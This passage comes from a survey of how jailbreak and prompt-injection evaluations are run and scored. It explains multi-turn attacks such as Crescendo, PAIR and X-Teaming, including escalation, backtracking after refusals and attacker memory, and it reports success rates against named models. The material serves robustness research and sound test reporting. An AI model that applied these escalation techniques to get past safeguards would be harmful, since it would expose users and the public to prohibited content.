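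5. A second judge checks the first one's reasoning, because GPT-4 sometimes acknowledged that a reply did what the task asked but declined to call it a success on safety grounds.
6. The verdict goes into the attacker model's record.

A run lasts up to ten rounds, and the program can backtrack up to ten times. In the published algorithm, a refused message also uses up a round, so a target that refuses often leaves the attacker fewer rounds to build up a conversation. The team made ten independent runs for each task.

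The main comparison used 50 tasks that Chao and colleagues selected from AdvBench, an older collection of harmful requests. It used the same judging procedure for all five methods, and GPT-4 was the attacker model for every method that needed one. The table shows the average share of successful runs, followed by the share of tasks on which at least one run succeeded.

| Method | How it produces messages | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro |
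|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendomation | Writes each turn after reading the last reply | 56.2% / 98% | 82.6% / 100% |
| PAIR | Revises a single prompt between attempts | 40.0% / 76% | 33.0% / 80% |
| Many-shot jailbreak | Puts about 100 examples of harmful answers before the request | 37.0% / 86% | 35.4% / 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | Writes all the turns in advance | 35.6% / 82% | 42.4% / 92% |
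| Chain of Attack | Plans a series of turns and adjusts it | 22.0% / 22% | 24.0% / 24% |

Crescendomation did best on both measures and on both targets. But the table doesn't show that attackers generally do better by reacting to the target. PAIR succeeded on fewer tasks than the many-shot jailbreak and the Contextual Interaction Attack, neither of which responds to the target during an attempt. Chain of Attack, which does respond, came last, although the team ran it once with its default settings instead of ten times. The comparison also used GPT-4 as the attacker, the judge and one of the two targets.

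Crescendomation succeeded against GPT-4 in 63.2% of runs on 100 HarmBench tasks, and at least once on 91% of the tasks. The many-shot jailbreak succeeded in 38.9% of runs, and at least once on 70% of the tasks.

#### Backtracking and longer conversations

To measure the effect of backtracking, the team ran 15 tasks against GPT-4 with limits of zero, five and ten backtracks. The effect varied by task. Every run of a political misinformation task succeeded even without backtracking, but the attack struggled without it when the task was an extremist manifesto. Allowing 20 rounds instead of ten partly made up for having fewer backtracks, and it helped considerably on some tasks, such as an article presenting self-harm as soothing.

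The limits on rounds and backtracks also affected a test of two defences that add a safety reminder to every user message. Both defences reduced the attack's success on the harder tasks and did little on the easier ones. On one drug-related task, the attack got past the Self-Reminder defence only after the team raised the limits. With the original limits, the defence would have received a perfect score on that task.

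#### Tasks that only people could break

Crescendomation failed on nine of the 100 HarmBench tasks, but the researchers succeeded on all nine by hand. The program also never got Llama 2 70B to write the manifesto or a sexually explicit scene in ten runs each, but people did.

Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. More than 500 people took part in their online competition. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants together broke 100%, and the automated search broke 69%. A large group has many more ideas and attempts than one program, so this doesn't mean the average participant was better. The attacker models in both studies are old, and newer ones may have closed some of the gap. But a tester who used only those older programs would have seen the remaining cases as successes for the safeguards.

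### A fixed strategy without fixed messages

Unlike a script, Crescendo adapts its messages to the conversation, even though it gives its attacker the same general instructions for every target and behaviour. In MT-JailBench, Zhang and colleagues distinguish an attack's strategy, its general plan for the conversation, from the way it generates messages. They classify Crescendo's strategy as fixed and its messages as "online", because the attacker model writes each one from the conversation so far.

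In the shop, a tester with a fixed strategy might start with a general question about discounts and then ask for more detail about whatever the assistant mentions. If one assistant talks about seasonal sales and another about staff benefits, the tester's second questions will differ, whereas a script would send both assistants the same one. The tester can publish the strategy and repeat it exactly, but the messages will depend on the assistant's replies.

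ActorBreaker, another attack in MT-JailBench, has the opposite combination. It invents a new plan for each behaviour, but it writes its messages before the conversation begins and changes them only when the target refuses. Attacks with more varied plans therefore don't necessarily react more to the target.

### Results on newer models

The scores for PAIR and Crescendomation describe models from 2023 and 2024, most of which companies have since replaced, so these scores are useful for understanding the methods but not for judging current products. More recent tests show that Crescendo still works on many models, though much less often on some.

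In the widest of these tests, published in May 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran live Crescendo attacks on 21 models, using 159 HarmBench behaviours and a controlled budget. The success rate ranged from 21.4% on Claude Haiku 4.5 to 87.4% on Ministral 3 8B, a small open model. They also ran X-Teaming, which plans several strategies for each behaviour, and CrescendoX, a new attack that combines Crescendo's method for writing messages with X-Teaming's for revising them and deciding when to retry.

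| Target | Crescendo | X-Teaming | CrescendoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.9% | 40.3% | 63.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 49.7% | 62.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% | 3.1% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5 | 25.2% | 32.7% | 38.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 18.2% |

A tester who used only X-Teaming would conclude that GPT-5 was about ten times as vulnerable as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but with Crescendo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly more vulnerable than GPT-5. CrescendoX was the strongest attack on 19 of the 21 models. The original Crescendo did better on the other two, both Claude models.

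Open models remain easier targets. *PsychoPass*, from June 2026, contains 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four of them. Overall, 69.6% succeeded, ranging from 48% on gpt-oss-120b to 81% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Successful attacks took 3.3 turns on average, and most failed attacks took more than twice as many. Many of Crescendo's successes in *ContextualJailbreak* were incomplete answers. It produced substantially harmful replies for 56% to 78% of behaviours, depending on the open model, but replies with the highest harm score for only 8% to 24%.

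Evidence on the more capable models of 2026 is less direct. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sent newer models the user messages from Crescendo conversations written against older ones. On the HarmBench behaviours, one conversation per behaviour succeeded 10.7% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6, 3.1% on GPT-5-mini and 28.9% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. With ten conversations per behaviour, the rates were 40.9%, 18.2% and 72.3%. The messages couldn't be adapted to the newer models' replies, so a live attack might well have succeeded more often.

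*ADVERSA* (2026) used a live attacker model, but in only 15 conversations. The attacker succeeded in two of five conversations against Claude Opus 4.6 and one of five each against Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Five conversations per model are far too few to rank the models. Three of the four successes also came on the first message, before the attacker had seen a reply it could react to.

Recent studies provide less evidence for PAIR. Neither MT-JailBench nor *CoFiBreak* includes it. The closest method in *CoFiBreak* is AutoDAN-Turbo, which also writes single prompts and learns between attempts, but keeps a library of strategies that worked. When Song and colleagues sent its saved prompts to the newer models, using ten prompts per HarmBench behaviour, the attack succeeded for 22.0% of behaviours on Claude Opus 4.6, 5.7% on GPT-5-mini and 40.3% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Crescendo's saved conversations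 did better on all three. The attacker in Jain and colleagues' 2026 test works more like PAIR, but the test involves rules such as keeping a referral code secret, which are hard to compare with refusing harmful requests.

All these results concern models released by early 2026, and newer ones may do better or worse. Crescendo still worked on these models after it had become well known. Two years after its publication, it succeeded on at least a fifth of the behaviours for every model in the MT-JailBench comparison.

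### What a success rate establishes

An attack that obtains a prohibited output shows that the target can produce it, but a failed attack shows only that this attacker didn't obtain the output within its budget. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because proving it would require showing that no attack works, and nobody can try every attack.

The success rate is therefore a lower bound on the target's vulnerability. Let $V$ be the share of the tested behaviours that at least one possible attacker could obtain from the target, using the access that the test allows. For an attacker $G$ with budget $B$, if the judge counts only real failures:

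$$\text{ASR}(G, B) \le V$$

If a tester uses several attackers on the same behaviours, the share that at least one of them obtains is also a lower bound on the share obtainable from the model, and it is at least as high as the best single attacker's. In MT-JailBench, at least 38.7% of the behaviours were obtainable from GPT-5 and at least 30.8% from Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though weaker attacks obtained fewer. These figures don't show that GPT-5 is more vulnerable, because the true share could be much higher for either model.

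The success rate of fixed scripts is also a lower bound, for the same reason. An adaptive attacker can pursue failures that no script reaches, which should bring the bound closer to the true value. But with one attempt each, MultiBreak's selected scripts succeeded more often against GPT-4.1-mini than X-Teaming did, so a tester who wants the highest bound has reason to use both.

A low rate can be statistically precise and still be misleading. PAIR succeeded on none of the 100 behaviours it tried on Claude-2. If those behaviours were a random sample of similar ones, the tester could be 95% confident that PAIR would succeed on less than about 3% of them:

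$$1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

This limit applies only to PAIR with the same attacker model, judge and budget, on behaviours of the same kind. Chao and colleagues recorded a 6% success rate on Claude-2, using Vicuna as the attacker model on 50 tasks from AdvBench. The researchers who used Crescendo by hand succeeded on all ten of their tasks. Testing more behaviours with PAIR would have reduced the statistical uncertainty, but it would not have shown what a different attacker could do.

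The attacker's own failures can also lower the rate. In *ADVERSA*, the attacker model refused to write three of its messages in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini faced fewer attacks. Counting those turns as resistance would mistake the attacker's safety training for Gemini's. Russinovich and colleagues also observed that GPT-4 sometimes refused to write attacks or to judge them.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a way to detect an attack that is too weak. The tester modifies the defended system to give it a known weakness, then runs the same attack on it. If the attack doesn't find that weakness, its failure on the original system is poor evidence of safety. The method was developed for adversarial examples, but a tester could do something similar in the shop by giving a copy of the assistant a known flaw, such as revealing the code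 to anyone who claims to be a new employee. An attacker that gets the code from this copy might still miss subtler flaws.

Successes need checking too, because the lower bound holds only if they are real. An attacker that tries many messages and keeps the highest-scoring ones may find messages that the judge scores wrongly instead of ones that make the target fail. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to rule this out.

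The bound also applies only to people with the same access as the attacker in the test. Carlini and colleagues recommend that developers state a threat model in advance, meaning what an attacker can know and do, and that anyone claiming to have broken the defence keep to it. If the shop's assistant has no edit button, the tester should start a new chat after a refusal instead of backtracking. If the shop blocks customers after five suspicious chats, the attack should end there unless customers can easily open new accounts.

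## The case that a score describes the whole test

Some researchers argue that the source of the messages, whether a fixed script or an adaptive attacker, is only one of several settings that determine a success rate, so the ASR describes the whole combination of target, attacker, budget and judge. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, for example, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) fit a separate curve to each combination of attacker, target and judge, and warn that a different set of requests could change the curve too.

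Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a medical trial. A researcher who compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one can't tell which drug is better, however many patients take part. They argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates have the same flaw.

Changing only the target's settings can greatly change the result. VentureBeat reported prompt injection results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

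### The arithmetic of the budget

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance $p$ of success and that no attempt affects another. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If $p$ is 5%, this gives about 54% for 15 attempts and 99% for 90. Jain and colleagues gave their attacker up to 15 rounds, and PAIR can try up to 90 prompts per behaviour. A tester could therefore report 5%, 54% or 99% for the same attacker and target.

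Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison with this problem. A method called Generation Exploitation had an ASR of 89% on Llama 2 13B, while an older attack, GCG, had 31%. But Generation Exploitation sampled 392 replies to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG got only one reply. Even a request with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

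They also measured the effect of repetition alone by sending 160 supposedly harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B and drawing 50 replies to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The study that supplied the requests had reported 31% for a single reply and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the apparent strength of elaborate attacks can come from the number of tries.

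Fixed-script tests also vary in how much effort goes into the attack. In *CoFiBreak*, sending ten saved Crescendo conversations per behaviour instead of one nearly quadrupled the success rate on Claude Opus 4.6. The search that produced each script also used computing time and calls to other models, which aren't included in the number of scripts sent to the target.

### Why real attempts don't follow the formula

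Some behaviours are much harder to obtain than others. Suppose the shop's assistant has 20 secrets. Ten of them have a 10% chance of leaking on each attempt, and the other ten never leak. The average chance is still 5%, but ASR@15 is about 40% rather than 54%, and ASR@90 is 50% rather than 99%. Once the first ten secrets have leaked, further attempts can't raise the ASR.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives real figures that differ from the formula's predictions in the same way. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success, independent of the others, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within 100.

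Feng and colleagues model these differences in difficulty. Let $\theta$ be the chance that one attempt at a particular behaviour succeeds. They assume that $\theta$ varies between behaviours according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For a large number of attempts $N$:

$$\text{ASR@}N = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\theta)^N\big] \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\, N^{-\alpha}$$

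Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over behaviours, and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share of behaviours that the attacker has not yet obtained shrinks as a power of $N$, much more slowly than in the simple formula. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a value the team used in simulations, making ten times as many attempts reduces that share to about 40% of its previous value.

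The team tested the model on 159 HarmBench behaviours, with three attacks, two targets and two judges. From 100 attempts per behaviour, it predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The error was 12.0 points when the team instead put each behaviour's observed success rate into the simple formula. That method treats a behaviour with no success in 100 attempts as impossible to obtain, although a few hundred more attempts would produce some of these behaviours.

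This model still assumes that attempts at the same behaviour are independent. An attacker that learns from its failures can make later attempts more likely to succeed, while a target that remembers earlier attempts may become more cautious. Some attempts may also be copies of one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a run that sent a target the same prompt 100 times with the target's randomness switched off, so the replies differed only because of small irregularities in the server's processing. The paper recommends reporting the number of different replies as a share of attempts.

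The rule for combining attempts can determine whether a larger budget raises or lowers the score. *The Great Pretender* uses a strict rule that counts an attack as successful only if all $k$ attempts succeed, so more attempts lower the score. With 15 attempts, an attack that works 95% of the time would score about 46% under this rule, but almost 100% under the usual one.

### Budgets that change the ranking of attacks

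An attack that succeeds most often on one attempt may fall behind when each attack gets more attempts. Feng and colleagues compared random changes to the letters of a prompt with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text to add to a request. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM had the higher success rate on a single attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 single-prompt attacks under the same limits on calls to the target, with refused and blocked calls counted toward the limit. In one of them, TAP, an attacker model develops a branching set of prompts and drops the weak ones. Another, Best-of-N, makes random changes to the prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had the higher success rate after five calls (60.5% to 43.5%), but Best-of-N had the higher rate after 100 (96.0% to 91.5%).

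An attack that reacts to the target isn't necessarily stronger than one that doesn't. The eight fixed templates of an attack called CodeAttack succeeded on an average of 90.7% of behaviours across five targets, compared with 70.3% for TAP and 60.8% for PAIR, which react to the target and could make up to 100 calls each. TAP and PAIR used a small attacker model with 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have narrowed the difference. None of the attacks used a conversation, so the result doesn't show how multi-turn scripts would compare.

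### Five multi-turn attacks under the same conditions

MT-JailBench is the most detailed test of how budgets and judges affect multi-turn attacks. Zhang and colleagues divided each attack into interchangeable parts: the judge, the strategy, the methods for writing and revising messages, and the rules for retrying or stopping. They tested five attacks on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two sizes of Llama 3, using 159 HarmBench behaviours. Qwen 2.5 32B wrote the messages for all five attacks.

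Crescendo and X-Teaming write their messages during the conversation, while Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker and Foot-in-the-Door write theirs beforehand. The requests in Foot-in-the-Door start with a harmless one and move gradually towards the prohibited behaviour.

In the generous setting, each attack could use five turns and up to 50 exchanges with the target, including retries. Each also kept most of its original search, such as X-Teaming's ten strategies and ActorBreaker's five plans. In the limited setting, each attack had five turns, at most ten exchanges, one strategy or plan, and no restarts.

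Each attack had its own judge. Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door used different yes-or-no judges, and the other three attacks used a judge that scores replies from 1 to 5. All three judges were GPT-4o with different instructions. Zhang and colleagues then recounted the results, accepting a success only if all three judges agreed. These are the success rates on GPT-5:

| Attack | Messages | Generous budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Generous budget, all judges | Limited budget, all judges |
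|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Live | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| X-Teaming | Live | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| Chain of Attack | Planned | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | Planned | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | Planned | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |

Chain of Attack ranked first and Crescendo last when each attack had a generous budget and its own judge. With a limited budget and a shared judge, X-Teaming ranked first and Crescendo second. The limited budget lowered Chain of Attack's score by 35 percentage points but hardly affected Foot-in-the-Door, whose high score depended almost entirely on using its own judge.

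The other three targets show similar changes. In this table, the first figure in each cell is for the generous budget and the attack's own judge, and the second is for the limited budget and all three judges:

| Attack | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% → 67.3% | 72.3% → 63.5% | 61.0% → 45.9% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% → 59.8% | 89.9% → 59.1% | 76.6% → 39.0% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% → 44.7% | 97.5% → 40.3% | 83.7% → 34.6% |
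| ActorBreaker | 64.8% → 19.5% | 59.8% → 17.6% | 52.2% → 18.9% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% → 17.6% | 92.5% → 28.9% | 93.1% → 22.6% |

#### What the judges disagreed about

The judges' instructions define a successful attack differently. For example, the Foot-in-the-Door judge counts a reply as unsafe if it gives specific harmful details, even alongside a warning. The Chain of Attack judge found less than half as many successes as the Foot-in-the-Door judge in the same Foot-in-the-Door conversations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge designed for one attack may count too many of that attack's attempts as successes.

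Requiring three judges to agree is stricter but not necessarily correct, because all three rely on GPT-4o and may make the same mistakes. The recount may also underrate attacks that stop when a lenient judge reports success, since they may end before obtaining a reply that the other judges would accept.

Even a single judge can distort a comparison between targets. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for one attempt per request. If $\alpha$ is now the true success rate, TPR the share of real failures of the safeguards that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, the expected ASR is:

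$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

Suppose two targets both fail half the time. On target A, the judge catches 76% of failures and flags 16% of harmless replies. On target B, it catches 90% and flags 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured ASR is 46% for A and 60% for B. Wrongly flagged replies can also accumulate when there are several attempts per behaviour.

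#### Planned and live messages

With both controls, the attacks that write messages live did better on every target. On GPT-5 they succeeded on 18.3% to 25.2% of behaviours, compared with 7.6% to 11.3% for the attacks that plan their messages. The difference was larger on GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. On Llama 3 8B, X-Teaming beat Chain of Attack by only 4 percentage points, or about seven behaviours.

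However, the planned attacks also adapted to some replies. ActorBreaker and Foot-in-the-Door revise a message when the target refuses it, and Chain of Attack revises one when the reply doesn't move closer to the goal. A fixed script would probably have done worse when a target refused. But the attacks also differ in their strategies and instructions, so writing messages live may not explain the whole difference.

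Zhang and colleagues swapped out one part of Crescendo at a time, with GPT-4o as the target. The success rate fell substantially when they replaced its message writer with one from another attack. Changing how it revised messages or decided when to retry had a more moderate effect. But the message writers differ in other ways besides whether they react to the target. A cleaner test keeps the attacker and its budget the same and changes only what the attacker can remember.

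### Many strategies or many runs

X-Teaming draws up different strategies before it starts, on the assumption that varied plans will find more failures. Zhang and colleagues compared this with repeating Crescendo's single strategy, with only chance variation in the messages. Both versions used the same rules for revising and retrying, and had up to 15 runs at each behaviour. Crescendo's version succeeded on many behaviours within the first few runs and X-Teaming's improved more gradually, but they eventually reached similar success rates.

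The conversations became about equally varied. The team measured the similarity of messages across runs, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. On Llama 3 70B, the opening messages averaged 0.784 for Crescendo and 0.756 for X-Teaming, so X-Teaming's list of strategies gave slightly more variety at the start. Over all turns, both averaged 0.784. A long list of strategies is weak evidence that a test covered more kinds of conversation.

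This also affects how to read results that combine several versions of an attack. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran PAIR on Mistral 7B in nine combinations, using each of its three sets of instructions with one, two or three rounds. The success rate ranged from 17% to 69% and averaged 39.7%. At three rounds, at least one set of instructions succeeded on 88% of behaviours.

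Maple and colleagues see the increase from 69% to 88% as evidence that different instructions expose different weaknesses. But the combined result allows up to nine calls to the target per behaviour, compared with three for the best single version, and they didn't run that version three times for comparison. Some of the increase may therefore come from the extra attempts.

### Whether a common budget is fair

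Giving every attack the same budget removes one source of unfairness, but it can put attacks designed for longer runs at a disadvantage. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) limits multi-turn attacks to one attempt of five turns and shortens single-prompt attacks to roughly the same number of calls. PAIR gets one series of five prompts, although its developers designed it to run 30 series of up to three. AutoDAN-Turbo gets only two main rounds to build its library of strategies. A low score under these limits shows that an attack works poorly with few calls, but it doesn't show that the attack is weak at its intended length.

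The limited setting in MT-JailBench has a similar effect on ActorBreaker and X-Teaming, which can't restart with a new plan. With all three judges, X-Teaming beat Crescendo on every target when the budget was generous. With the limited budget, Crescendo won on all targets except GPT-5. The finding that Crescendo was usually the strongest attack therefore applies only to small budgets.

Crescendo's scores stayed steady with the larger budget because its generous setting allowed more retries within a conversation but no new conversations. The original experiments, with ten independent runs per task, showed that Crescendo can benefit greatly from a larger budget when that budget includes new conversations.

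Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *Jailbreak Foundry*. They ran 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and judge, but kept each attack's published settings. This is fairer to long searches and suits testers who want to know what each published attack can do, but it can't show which attack makes better use of each call.

Plotting success against budget avoids choosing a single limit. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al. (2026) point out that with a limit of ten tries, a model that complies on the first try and one that complies on the tenth both have an ASR of 100%. They plot success against the computation that the target, attacker and judge use. He et al. use calls to the target instead, because companies rarely disclose how much computation their models need. Measuring computation also makes a larger target look more resistant simply because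 it uses more of it to run.

A curve doesn't remove all of the unfairness. An attack set up for 50 exchanges may use the first ten differently from one set up for ten, so the early part of its curve may understate what it could do if it were set up for fewer exchanges. The part of the curve within the limits that real users face is the most relevant to a safety decision.

### What remains true of the model

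A score that describes the whole test can still reveal something about the target. In MT-JailBench, attack success rates against GPT-5 ranged from 7.6% to 81.1%, but GPT-5 had the lowest rate of the four targets for all five attacks, with either budget, and with either the attack's own judge or all three judges. This is good evidence that GPT-5 resisted these kinds of attack better than the other three models.

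By contrast, whether GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked higher depended on which attack the tester used. A tester can be more confident in a ranking that stays the same when the attacker, budget and judge change than in one from a single test, whether the messages are fixed or adaptive.

### What a report needs to state

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) recorded attack results with the target, the judge, the attacker's access and the number of attempts allowed. When a study left out any of these details, they kept only a narrower claim, stated in words. They also recommend fixing the number of attempts before the test so that testers can't choose the most convenient limit afterwards.

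Multi-turn tests need more detail because they can use their budget in more ways. Together, the findings above suggest that a report should include the following:

| Part of the test | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Target | Model version, operator's instructions, sampling settings, filters and tools, and whether it remembers earlier turns and attempts |
| Behaviours | The full list or how the testers chose it, and who checked that fulfilling each request would break the stated policy |
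| Attacker | The scripts and how the testers selected them, or the attacker model and its instructions, and whether it sees replies, scores or notes from earlier attempts |
| Budget | Limits on turns, retries, restarts and calls to the target, whether refused messages count, and calls to the attacker model separately |
| Attempts | Whether they are independent, what changes between them and how many produced different replies |
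| Judge | Model, instructions and cut-off score, its error rates for each target and attack, and whether the attacker uses its scores |
| Counting | Whether the judge scores every reply or only the last, whether one success is enough, and what the denominator is |
| Results | ASR@1 and the curve up to the full budget, with the best, average and combined results if the testers tried several versions |

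The row on behaviours matters even when the rest of the test is sound. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier study had presented as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. Fulfilling the request would have been a clear violation in only one case, borderline in seven, and clearly allowed in two. A high ASR on this set is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

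Testers should also keep a record of every attempt, including failures. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published papers often define their ASR ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the accompanying code. With a complete record, another researcher can apply a different judge or counting rule without running the attacks again. They can also work out what would have happened if the same attack had stopped earlier, but not what it would have achieved with a larger budget.

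## Whether reacting to the target's replies makes the difference

An adaptive attacker usually reads the target's replies and gets more attempts than a fixed script. Either advantage could explain a higher success rate, and comparing different attacks can't show which one does. In MT-JailBench, the attacks that Zhang and colleagues class as live beat the planned ones under the same budget and judges, but the two groups also used different strategies and instructions.

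A better test keeps the attacker the same and changes only the number of attempts or what the attacker can see of the earlier ones. Jain and colleagues did both with their benchmark, Security Arena.

### Fifteen attempts instead of one

Each of the 21 scenarios gives the target a job, lets the attacker write part of the material the target works on, and defines failure in a way that a program can check. In one scenario, the target must list the action items from a meeting transcript, part of which the attacker controls, without including a certain account number. In another, a coding assistant has a previous user's password in its context and must not reveal it. Eleven scenarios involve instructions hidden in the target's material, and six involve leaks of private data. The target only writes text and has no access to real software.

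Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both attacker and target, which makes nine pairs. Each pair went through every scenario five times, for 945 battles in total. In each battle, one attacker made up to 15 attempts at one scenario, stopping at the first success. The attacker saw its earlier messages, the replies and the check results, while the target answered each attempt in a new session.

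Jain and colleagues then worked out what they would have found if they had stopped each battle earlier:

| Attempts counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Successes in 945 battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 3 |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 35 |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 48 |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 85 |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 108 |

A tester who allowed only one attempt would have found almost nothing wrong with any of the three models. The success rate was still rising at 15 attempts, so a higher limit would probably have revealed more failures.

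In an abstract on the ICML conference website, Jain and colleagues give slightly higher figures for 15 attempts, from 8.3% to 19.0%. These percentages correspond to 121 successes instead of 108. The 13 extra successes equal the number of battles that ended early on an event the later scoring rules don't count as a success.

The increase from one attempt to 15 doesn't show that the replies mattered, because 15 attempts would beat one even if the attacker learned nothing. The timing of the successes is more informative. If every attempt at a scenario had the same chance of success, the first attempt would produce at least as many successes as any later one, since the easiest battles would end first. But the first attempt produced three successes, and the second and third together produced 32. The success rate rose after the first attempt, perhaps because the attacker learned from the reply,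 or because it had used its first message to probe the target.

### Taking away the attacker's memory

Jain and colleagues directly tested whether reacting to the target's replies matters, using three scenarios with Opus and GPT-5.4 as attackers and as targets. Every attacker had 15 attempts, but in half of the battles it could not see its earlier messages or the replies to them. Attackers that could see this history won 13 of 36 battles, and those that could not won none of 36. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.00007).

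The attackers without history in effect made 15 first attempts, so their failure is consistent with the main experiment, in which only 3 of 945 first attempts succeeded. Making more attempts seems to have helped very little on its own in these scenarios.

It is much less clear how much history helped than whether it did. Each combination of scenario, attacker and target had only three battles. Attackers won none of the 36 battles without history, but their true success rate could still be as high as 9.6%. The benefit also depended on the attacker. Opus won 11 of its 18 battles with history, while GPT-5.4 won only two of 18, too few to show that history helped it at all. In two of Opus's wins, the target approved code that the attacker had already repaired, so these may not be real failures by the target. Without those two, attackers won 11 battles with history and none without.

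The experiment also took away the target's replies, the results of the check and the attacker's record of its own messages all at once. Without that record, the attacker may have sent nearly the same message 15 times. An attacker that could see only its own earlier messages might have done better simply by not repeating itself.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, separated these effects in a larger test. Their attacker could make up to three prompt injections against an AI agent that used software tools to complete a task. In the normal version, the attacker could see how the agent behaved between injections. The target was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and each version of the test had 1,187 cases.

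| What the attacker could see | Successes | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Its earlier injections and the target's behaviour | 460 | 38.8% |
| The target's behaviour, but not its own earlier injections | 425 | 35.8% |
| Its earlier injections, but not the target's later behaviour | 437 | 36.8% |
| The history of a different task | 427 | 36.0% |
| No history at all | 351 | 29.6% |

Removing all the history lowered the success rate by 9 percentage points. Removing only the attacker's own messages or only the target's later behaviour lowered it by 2 to 3 points, which is close to what chance could produce in a single run of this size. The attacker could apparently use either one to make up for the loss of the other.

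The team also varied the number of injections. The attack succeeded 28.6% of the time with one injection and 29.6% with three injections and no history. In a separate run with up to three injections and full history, it succeeded 39.3% of the time. As in Security Arena, extra attempts helped mainly when the attacker could see the earlier ones.

However, the attacker kept about 70% of the benefit when it was given the history of a different task, which contained nothing about how the target had behaved in the current one. An empty history may have confused the attacker, because it was trained with a history in its input, or any history may have prompted it to vary its messages. Either way, reading this particular target's replies is probably worth less than 9 points.

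Even without history, this attacker kept about three quarters of its successes, whereas the attackers in Security Arena lost all of theirs. Training probably explains this difference too. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues had trained their attacker against versions of the same target, so it had already learned much of what worked. Opus and GPT-5.4, without such training, had to learn this during the test.

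Two smaller experiments also kept the budget constant. *ANGLER* (2026) tests agents that use websites, with 100 attempts on each of nine sites. The full attack succeeded 14.6% of the time, compared with 11.3% when the attacker got no feedback from experience. The success rate fell further, to 10.3%, without a rule that directs more attempts to whatever has worked so far. These differences are modest, and the difference for feedback is only slightly larger than chance could readily explain.

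*Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026) examines memory within a conversation. Its attacker backtracks by withdrawing unsuccessful messages. With up to five attempts per behaviour, the full method succeeded on 51.1% of behaviours. The success rate was 35.6% without backtracking and 36.1% with backtracking but no memory of the withdrawn messages. Restoring that memory as explicit feedback raised the rate to 48.3%.

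Backtracking therefore barely helped an attacker that kept no record of the messages it had withdrawn. Crescendo's attacker keeps every refused message in its record, so some of the benefit that Russinovich and colleagues found from backtracking may come from that record, and not only from hiding the refusal from the target.

### Attacks that succeed without reading replies

An attack can have a high success rate without reading the target's replies. *SEMA-Auto* compares attacks that plan every message in advance with attacks that respond to the target. One planned attack, SEMA, uses a model trained to write a complete seven-message conversation. The SEMA-Auto attack uses a similar model that reads each reply and decides when to stop.

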